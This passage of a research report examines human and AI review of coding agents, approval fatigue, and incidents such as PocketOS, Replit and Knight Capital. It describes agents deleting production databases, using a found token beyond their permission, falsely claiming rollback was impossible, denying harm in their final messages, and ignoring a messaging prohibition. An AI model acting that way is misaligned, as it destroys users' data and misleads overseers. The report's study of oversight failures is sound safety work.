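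The 31.3% is a relative increase, and it isn't clear whether it applies to the share of changes that went unreviewed or to their number. If it applies to the share, that could have risen from 1% to 1.3% or from 30% to 39%. If it applies to the number, part of the increase comes from developers merging 16.2% more changes overall, and the share rose by only about 13%. The incident figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, which with 16.2% more merges would mean about 36% more incidents per merge. The figures may come from different sets of companies, but that wouldn't make the largest one typical. Faros' *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* suggests that reviewers can't keep pace with the volume. That is plausible and agrees with He and colleagues, although merge records don't show why changes went unreviewed.

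Faros presents its results as a rebuttal of Google's DORA research programme, whose 2025 report concluded that strong engineering practices protect teams from AI's drawbacks. DORA's evidence comes from surveys, and Faros objects that developers may feel productive while problems build up elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of using opinion surveys to measure incidents. But Faros has a commercial interest in companies worrying about what they can't see, and its customers aren't a random sample of software teams. Its records are better evidence than a survey of whether anyone left a review, but a survey is more likely to pick up people who read a change without recording it.

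Estimates of how often public code gets reviewed depend heavily on how researchers count. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review on 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, and agents had written 72% of the review comments on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that almost every pull request in the median project gets a review. A few large projects that merge thousands of changes without review can dominate a combined total.

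The projects in that study that skipped reviews did so selectively. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human authors, the figure stayed between 8% and 14% for every type of change. This looks more like a judgement about risk than a general drop in standards, though a faulty test can let many later errors through.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. The typical gap between review rates for AI-assisted and other changes was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. Comments per thousand lines fell for all changes, including those without AI. Faros reports 25% more comments per pull request, but the average pull request was 51.3% larger, so its figures also imply that comments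 per line fell, by about 17%. Some of those comments came from AI reviewers, so human attention per line may have fallen further.

### How often people catch a bad command

Even if enough people are available, they may stop looking closely after many approvals, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, it replaced one ordinary request on screen with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after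 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with access to a live database. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, which it used to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check. But 13.6% is far below what adequate review would achieve. The retailer's cost model assumed that approval stops 70% of errors, which made it worth up to $48 per action. At 13.6%, approval would be worth about $9, less than the $40 it costs.

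People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that a person reviewing one substantial piece of work doesn't just approve it automatically, though the figure isn't a detection rate, because some users may have changed their minds. That is a point in favour of checkpoint review over hundreds of small approvals. Users have also been opting out of the small approvals, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting in a mode that skips them altogether.

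Reviewers can also err by deferring to a recommendation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but were still right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The retailer could reduce this effect by having its reviewer estimate a few prices from the supplier's list before seeing the agent's.

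### Apache's two review policies

Long before AI wrote any code, software developers argued about whether to review changes before or after they took effect. *Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008) describes a study of the Apache web server, whose volunteer developers used both methods. Under review-then-commit, a developer emailed a proposed change to the others and added it to the shared code after they had discussed it. Under commit-then-review, a trusted developer added the change first and the others read it afterwards.

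Apache began committing changes before review because reviewing them first wasted its developers' time. A slide titled *Commit-then-Review 1998* lists the problems, including the main developers' fragmented time and the gap between when they worked and when reviews took place. It proposes committing changes before review where the developers are likely to agree.

A larger study, *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014), compared review before a commit with review after it at Apache and several other projects. At Apache, reviews after the commit were about 37% shorter and covered about 26% fewer issues, after allowing for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and the experience of the people involved.

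Across the projects that reviewed after committing, half of the reviews that drew a response got the first response within about two to four hours, and three-quarters within 13 hours. Only 2% to 3% of the issues came up more than a week later. This is quick for volunteers. The number of reviews also rose and fell with the number of commits, which Rigby and colleagues take as a sign that the method hadn't become the "commit-then-whatever" that one Apache developer feared.

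These figures cover only problems that somebody raised. About 8% of Apache's commits received a reply, and the developers' custom was to reply only if they had something to add. The other 92% may have been fine, or nobody may have read them closely, and a silent approval is ambiguous in the same way. Reviewers may have raised fewer issues with changes already committed because they reviewed them less thoroughly, or because trusted developers made fewer mistakes.

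Apache also had advantages that a company with a busy agent may lack. Only developers who had earned the right could commit before review, and the core developers were expected to review every commit. Changes were small, with a median of between 12 and 35 lines across the projects. The 32,000 commits in just under ten years averaged about nine a day, whereas the retailer's agents take 10,000 actions a day. A commit changed the version that developers worked on, and most users got it only with a later release. In the retailer's terms, Apache reviewed much of its work after the commit but before promotion.

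Under Apache's "lazy" review, a core developer posted a change and set a deadline for comments, and if nobody answered, the others were assumed to have approved it. A company with too few reviewers may be tempted by a similar arrangement, which saves time if colleagues read each proposal. But if the retailer promoted staged prices whenever nobody objected within an hour, it would count a reviewer who was away at lunch as having approved them.

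Reviews with twice as many reviewers covered about 46% more issues and lasted about 140% longer. Some of this is probably due to the changes under review, since controversial ones attract more people and more argument. Reviewers were also scarce. Apache's most active reviewers took part in 72% of its post-commit reviews, so losing one or two of them could have greatly affected review.

### Finding the faulty step

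A reviewer who knows that a result is wrong may still need to find the step that caused the error. The retailer can restore 2,000 prices from a snapshot without knowing the cause. But if the error came from a conversion script that the agent also used for another brand, the reviewer must find that step to know that the other brand's prices need checking. An agent's log can run to hundreds of steps, and the one that caused the error may look no different from the rest.

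In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this search. They built a test set, Who&When, from logs of failed tasks in 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Models identified the agent more accurately when they read the whole log at once, and the step more accurately when they read one entry at a time.

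*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find and classify 841 errors that people had labelled in 148 logs. The best model at the time scored 11%.

Models have improved much since the spring of 2025, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. But the coding agent's wrong first attempts in Pinto's study of database incidents suggest that the difficulty remains. Some failures also have no single faulty step. If an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction at step 3 and could have noticed its mistake at step 40, two careful people might reasonably mark different steps.

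The retailer can have the software compare a few converted prices with the supplier's list after each stage. The first failed check narrows the search to one stage, so the reviewer has perhaps 20 steps to read instead of 300.

### Whether AI reviewers solve the problem

AI reviewers could help with the shortage of human reviewers because they can read every change within minutes and don't get tired. Companies have adopted them quickly. In Faros' data, the share of pull requests that AI agents review rose from zero to 25% between the 2025 and 2026 reports. At the company that He and colleagues studied, it reached 84%.

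AI reviewers catch some things that people miss. Anthropic showed its testers a set of dangerous commands, then ran the same commands through the classifier that checks its coding agent's actions, which blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also reported how much the classifier's catches overlapped with the testers'.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
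| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a tired human to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16. They may have refused fewer because the commands that the classifier allowed looked more like ordinary work.

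Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in this experiment, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The same doubt applies to a test at Faros, which ran AI review on 28 changes that its engineers had approved and merged. The AI reported critical problems in all 28. Either the engineers had missed something serious every time, or the AI labeled some less serious problems as critical.

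Data from real use provides some support for the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But a model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from people who don't. The classifier initially missed 12% of artificial attacks designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

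These tests mostly concern visibly dangerous commands. In one of Anthropic's cases, someone asked its agent for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control. A reviewer can see the mismatch by comparing the request with the command. The retailer's missing sales tax is harder to spot because the request, the commands and the copied figures all agree.

An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the AI whose work it reviews. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This was more likely when the models shared a provider or design, but the more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Using another company's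 model as the reviewer therefore probably helps, but less than it would if the two models' errors were independent.

Suppose the agent leaves 20 errors in a batch. Eight are slips, such as a misplaced decimal point, and a second model catches 90% of those. The other 12 come from misreading the retailer's discount rule. The second model misreads the rule the same way, so it catches only 10% of them. In total, it finds about eight of the 20 errors. If the retailer had tested the second model by planting misplaced decimal points, it would have expected the model to catch 18. Planted errors should therefore include mistakes the agent has made.

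Models can also miss the same error because they have the same information. Neither a model nor a person can detect that a supplier has stopped including tax from the price list alone. Giving the reviewer the supplier's latest invoice would help the retailer more than switching to another model. An ordinary program that compares the two documents might do even better, since it can't misread the discount rule the way a language model can.

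Even companies that sell these tools don't yet recommend replacing human reviewers with AI everywhere. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Faros suggests deciding in advance which parts of the code need a human reviewer, which need an AI and which need both. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and tracking the code that nobody reads any more.

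The retailer could have an AI check all 2,000 price changes against the supplier's invoices and then give its reviewer three hours. The reviewer should spend some of that time on the changes the AI flagged, some on the most expensive products, and the rest on a random sample of changes the AI passed. Without the random sample, the retailer won't learn what the AI misses.

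## Incidents in which several controls failed

When one control fails, another can often make up for it, so serious incidents usually happen only when several fail at once. The table shows what happened in five such incidents, both at staging and at each of the four links that a timely reversal depends on.

| Incident | Staging | Recorded | Noticed | Acted on | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
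| **PocketOS, April 2026** | Not isolated from production | Yes | Within ten minutes | Quickly by the customer, slowly by the host | Yes, but too late for many bookings |
| **Replit, July 2025** | Missing | Yes | Soon | Yes, against the agent's advice | Yes |
| **Claude Opus 5, July 2026** | Production took the place of the test copy | Yes | Soon | Yes | Mostly |
| **Kiro, December 2025** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly after 13 hours |
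| **Knight Capital, August 2012** | One server kept old code | Yes | Not before trading began | Yes, with the wrong remedy | No, the rollback spread the fault |

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. A single request removed the production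 database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

PocketOS had a staging environment, but it wasn't isolated because the agent could reach a working credential for production. The next two steps worked. The request identified the volume it deleted, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

Recovery was much slower. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could get the data back. The newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

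Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, has a happier ending.

| | Crane, a day after the deletion | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Token** | Every token has full authority, and nothing warned him of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process didn't make the choice clear |
| **Backups** | The request deleted them along with the data | Separate offsite backups survived, and the customer's own backups only looked unavailable |
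| **Recovery** | PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup | The customer has all its data back |

The two accounts of recovery differ mainly because Crane wrote his before the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that Railway first indicated it couldn't recover the data, then restored it. Crane could hardly have known about the offsite copies, since the Railway documentation he quotes says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

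The reversal recovered all the data but at least partly missed the reversal window, because a Saturday booking stops being useful once the customer is at the counter. PocketOS had also been running on the old backup in the meantime, so simply replacing it with the recovered database would have erased any bookings made since.

Another Railway customer had lost production data through the same kind of request eleven days earlier, apparently without an agent. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes and asks whether Railway has any copy. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the company's 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through its dashboard. Railway says it keeps offsite backups whether or not a customer asks for them, but the employee's reply doesn't mention them. PocketOS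 may have got its data back partly because Crane's complaint attracted so much attention. An organisation shouldn't count on such an exceptional rescue when it estimates its chance of reversing an action.

Both cases also show that a safeguard can cover actions taken by people but not those taken by software. Someone who deleted a volume through the dashboard had two days to undo it, but an agent that sent the request directly had none. After the PocketOS incident, sungkhum asked about this in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and Railway's staff replied that direct requests now had the same two-day delay. This is a better remedy than asking agents to be careful because it makes the deletion reversible, and it would have helped the earlier customer just as much.

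### A rollback that Replit's agent called impossible

Jason Lemkin's database at Replit had less protection than PocketOS's. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted the database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software. The data included records of more than 1,200 company executives. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission, but he had no separate development database. The agent was therefore experimenting on the live application's data, and its instructions were the only safeguard.

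Lemkin was working with the agent at the time, so he found out quickly. The agent told him that rollback was impossible, but he tried it anyway and it worked.

The agent's false advice could have made a recoverable mistake permanent. Suppose the retailer's agent gave the same advice after every error and half of the staff believed it. In the earlier example, people would then act on 45% of the errors they noticed instead of 90%, and the chance of a timely reversal would fall from 75% to about 38%, even though the snapshots were as good as before. Staff should find out whether rollback is possible from the system that stores the snapshots, or from an engineer who knows it, and never from the agent that made the mistake.

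Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation matters more, because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

### A production database in place of the test copy

A later case shows how separation can fail when the agent holds credentials for both sides. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer asked a Claude Opus 5 agent to repair the structure of a personal project's database. The agent used Prisma, a program that manages database structures, to compare two versions of the structure. Some comparisons require a shadow database, a disposable copy that Prisma can empty and rebuild. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address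 instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

In this incident, the testing step caused the damage. A person approving commands might well have let this one through, because it was called "migrate diff" and a diff is normally just a list of differences. To catch the mistake, they would have had to notice that one of the addresses was wrong. A credential that worked only on the test copy would have made the mistake harmless, but the developer had given the agent access to production.

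The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Rebuilding is slower than rollback and depends on someone remembering what was there. The evidence for this case is thin. It comes from the developer's Reddit post and two websites that wrote about it. One website dates the deletion to early August, while the database dates it to 28 July.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

The facts are more disputed for an interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. Reuters summarises a Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

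Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted. It affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer asked about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. According to The Decoder, Amazon said that the second incident didn't involve a customer-facing AWS service and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

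The explanations are partly compatible. A narrower role would have prevented the agent from deleting the environment, and the role wouldn't have mattered if the agent had chosen a less destructive repair. Amazon is probably right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment too, but that doesn't show that a person would have done so as often. The role may have mattered more because an agent was using it.

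Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to production, along with other safeguards it doesn't name. It added this review after an error it was able to reverse, which counts against relying on reversal alone, even if the interruption was as minor as Amazon says.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated systems caused this kind of failure before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to stock exchanges, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, described the failure in detail in its 2013 order against the firm.

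Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting on 1 August. It installed the code on its eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The main benefit of a gradual release is seeing how new code behaves on a few servers before installing it on the rest, but Knight could not see this because the code had no live orders to handle until the programme started.

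The server with the old code still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that marker restarted it on the old server. Power Peg was designed to send smaller orders until the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how much had been filled. Power Peg therefore kept buying and selling after the customer's order was filled.

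From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived, so they missed the problem when a repair would still have cost almost nothing.

Once trading began, people noticed the problem quickly but didn't know the cause. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. All eight servers now had the old code, and incoming orders still had the marker that activated it, so the fault spread from one server to the rest. The rollback had restored the earlier programs but not the earlier form of the orders they received, a combination nobody had tested. The retailer could make the same mistake if it restored old checkout software but left the new price table in place.

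While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made about four million trades in 154 stocks in roughly 45 minutes. It accumulated positions worth more than $6 billion in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Stopping the software didn't reverse the trades, and the firm had to close the positions at a loss.

### European rules for automated trading

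Since January 2018, the European Union has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have most of the controls Knight lacked. The technical rules are in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589. They predate AI agents, but they are probably the most complete legal version of the arrangement this report examines. An algorithm may place thousands of orders without individual approval, provided the firm tests, limits and monitors it.

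| What the regulation requires | How it bears on Knight's failure |
|---|---|
| **An environment for testing that is separate from production** | A test of mixed old and new versions could have revived Power Peg harmlessly |
| **Controlled deployment, with preset limits on instruments, orders, positions and trading venues** | The first day's losses would have had a ceiling |
| **Automatic limits on the value, volume and repetition of orders** | The orders would have stopped without anyone diagnosing the fault |
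| **Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of the event** | Staff would have had an alert designed for action instead of 97 emails |
| **A kill function that cancels some or all unexecuted orders at once** | Staff could have stopped the trading before they understood it |
| **A yearly self-assessment and validation of systems and controls** | A review might have found the disused function or the disconnected limit |

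If Knight's loss had built up evenly, it would have grown by about $170,000 a second. Knight would have lost $850,000 before an alert at five seconds, and another $51 million if a person then took five minutes to decide. The automatic limits therefore matter more than the alerts. Under the rule on repetition, an algorithm that has run a set number of times switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The retailer could apply the same rule to its pricing agent, stopping it after every 500 changes.

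The kill function cancels only orders that haven't yet led to a trade, but the regulation requires that compliance staff either have access to it or can always reach someone who does. Australia's statistics portal had no such arrangement with OpenAI, which sent its warning to a public address for tip-offs.

Firms can meet these legal requirements badly. A yearly review could also be too slow for AI agents, whose models and instructions may change several times in a month. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring a new review of material changes to trading systems before they go live.

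### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

Incident reports usually name a cause without testing it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to test reported causes by rebuilding the incidents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, developed at Texas A&M University, uses AI agents to collect reports and build offline replicas with invented data. Each replica has an incident version, and nearly all also have a matched control that lacks only the hazard reported as the cause. After each run, ordinary code checks whether the harm occurred, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

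For the Replit incident, both versions ask an agent to fix a bug during a code freeze. In the incident version, the software's tests use the live database and recreate one of its tables. In the control, they use a temporary database. If H is the hazard and h the harm, the effect of the hazard on a given model is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where "do" means that the researchers set the condition themselves. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. That supports the shared database as a cause. The models differed, though. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 66 runs, and two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, stopped to ask for permission.

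Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 96 of 108 replicas. The five current models reproduced 57 of these in the main runs, older or weaker models reproduced another 23, and the last 16 needed changes such as more time or a product detail missing from the report. The 89% success rate therefore means that some model could usually cause the reported harm. Individual current models caused harm less often, in 18% to 33% of incident runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs. Each model ran each version only three times, and the difference between versions was statistically significant under the study's test for 32 replicas.

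Of 72 incidents that caused harm outside a test or demonstration, 62 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common result (32 cases). The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23), such as mistaking a production database for a test one, and unchecked authority (21), where an agent took a major step that a person would normally have to confirm. Attackers were more common among the replicas, appearing in 60 of the 108, because researchers publish many demonstrations of attacks.

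Crane complained that he had paid for the best model and still lost his data. The study suggests that a better model would have given him little protection. Differences between replicas accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for only 2%. The five models are fairly recent, so the differences between models might be larger if older ones were included. But the result fits the PocketOS and Replit incidents, where the agent's access mattered more than its skill.

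Agents also gave little warning of what they were about to do. A separate model read 164 harmful sessions from two of the models. In 64 of them, the agent had already seen evidence of the hazard, such as a list of empty placeholder files, but never mentioned the hazard before it acted. To catch these cases, a monitor would have needed to recognise the hazard, because the agent's reasoning contained no signs of bad intentions to flag.

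Wang and colleagues then changed one thing at a time in replicas where a model had caused harm in at least two of three runs. Written reminders had very different effects depending on their content.

| Change | Share of runs with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| **No change** | 85% to 98% |
| **A note of the same length that doesn't mention the hazard** | 83% to 98% |
| **The user's rule, stated again** | 67% to 80% |
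| **A note that states the hazard** | 58% to 82% |
| **A note that states the hazard and its consequence** | 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| **A safe method, available but not mentioned in the task** | 67% to 100% |
| **A safe method, named in the task** | 17% to 60% |

Repeating "make no changes without permission" would therefore probably not have saved Lemkin's database. Warning the agent right after each step that running the tests would wipe the live records might have saved it. But whoever writes such a warning already knows about the hazard and could often remove it. If the retailer knows that its tests empty the live price table, it should run them on a different table. Warnings are more useful for hazards that can't be removed, and the tool that carries out a dangerous command is a good place to put them.

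Prohibitions also failed in a replica of the Hugging Face incident. Wang and colleagues gave half of the agents an impossible task and listed a shared message board in the configuration. In a version with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of the 50 agents with impossible tasks still posted. When the configuration listed a read-only service instead and there was no rule, none of 70 agents posted.

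No harm occurred in 135 runs where a user was asked to confirm actions, but the user was a simulation that approved only what the task had asked for. Human users can be less careful. In Anthropic's testing, 86% of human testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Confirmation also reduced the share of tasks that GPT-5.6-luna completed from 40% to 26%, although the other four models completed more with it.

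When another model rebuilt eleven incidents without seeing the original replicas, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the incident repeated. In seven replicas, the control version differed from the incident version in more than the hazard, so those other differences may account for part of the measured effect.

### How often the controls worked

Incidents provide very little evidence of how often controls succeed. Suppose one company's agents make 100 serious errors in a year and its staff reverse 99 of them in time, while another company's agents make two and its staff reverse one. Each company has one incident to report, but the first reversed 99% of its errors in time and the second only 50%. Outsiders can't see this difference unless they also know how many errors were reversed.

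Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, the incidents suitable for replication rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, and those without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Agents may have become more dangerous, companies may be using more of them, or journalists and users may have become more interested in reporting their mistakes. Calculating an incident rate would require the number of actions the agents took, which companies rarely publish. The products in the catalogue also come mostly from companies that have many users or regularly disclose incidents. Anthropic's products are involved in 53 incidents and OpenAI's in 50, partly because the count includes both companies' own evaluations.

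The retailer can estimate q for its own agents if it records every error that staging, monitoring or a reviewer catches, and how long each reversal took. These records would still omit the errors that nobody noticed, which is another reason to plant some errors.

### When accounts of the cause conflict

News reports can get the cause of an incident wrong. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the loss of a finished season to an AI agent, but according to Wang and colleagues, the Swedish broadcaster's own investigation found human error. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available and corrected 76, usually to fix a number, a date or the name of a model. Only two records conflicted outright with their sources.

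The agent's explanation doesn't establish why it acted. When Crane asked it about the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as a written confession. The explanation may be correct, but the agent gave it in response to an accusation, with the outcome already known. In the replicas, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, so an agent's explanation of harm can also be wrong. Even the log of tool calls may not show why an agent acted.

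Rebuilding an incident doesn't always help either. Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the deletion attributed to Kiro with any model. The public reports describe the harmful command and almost nothing that came before it, so the researchers had to guess what the engineer had asked for and what the agent had seen. Their result therefore isn't evidence for Amazon's side of the dispute. To find out whether the agent or the permissions mattered more, someone would need the original instructions, the model's version, the log and the role's exact permissions, none of which Amazon has published. They could then rerun the task with a narrower role, and separately with other agents or engineers using the same role.
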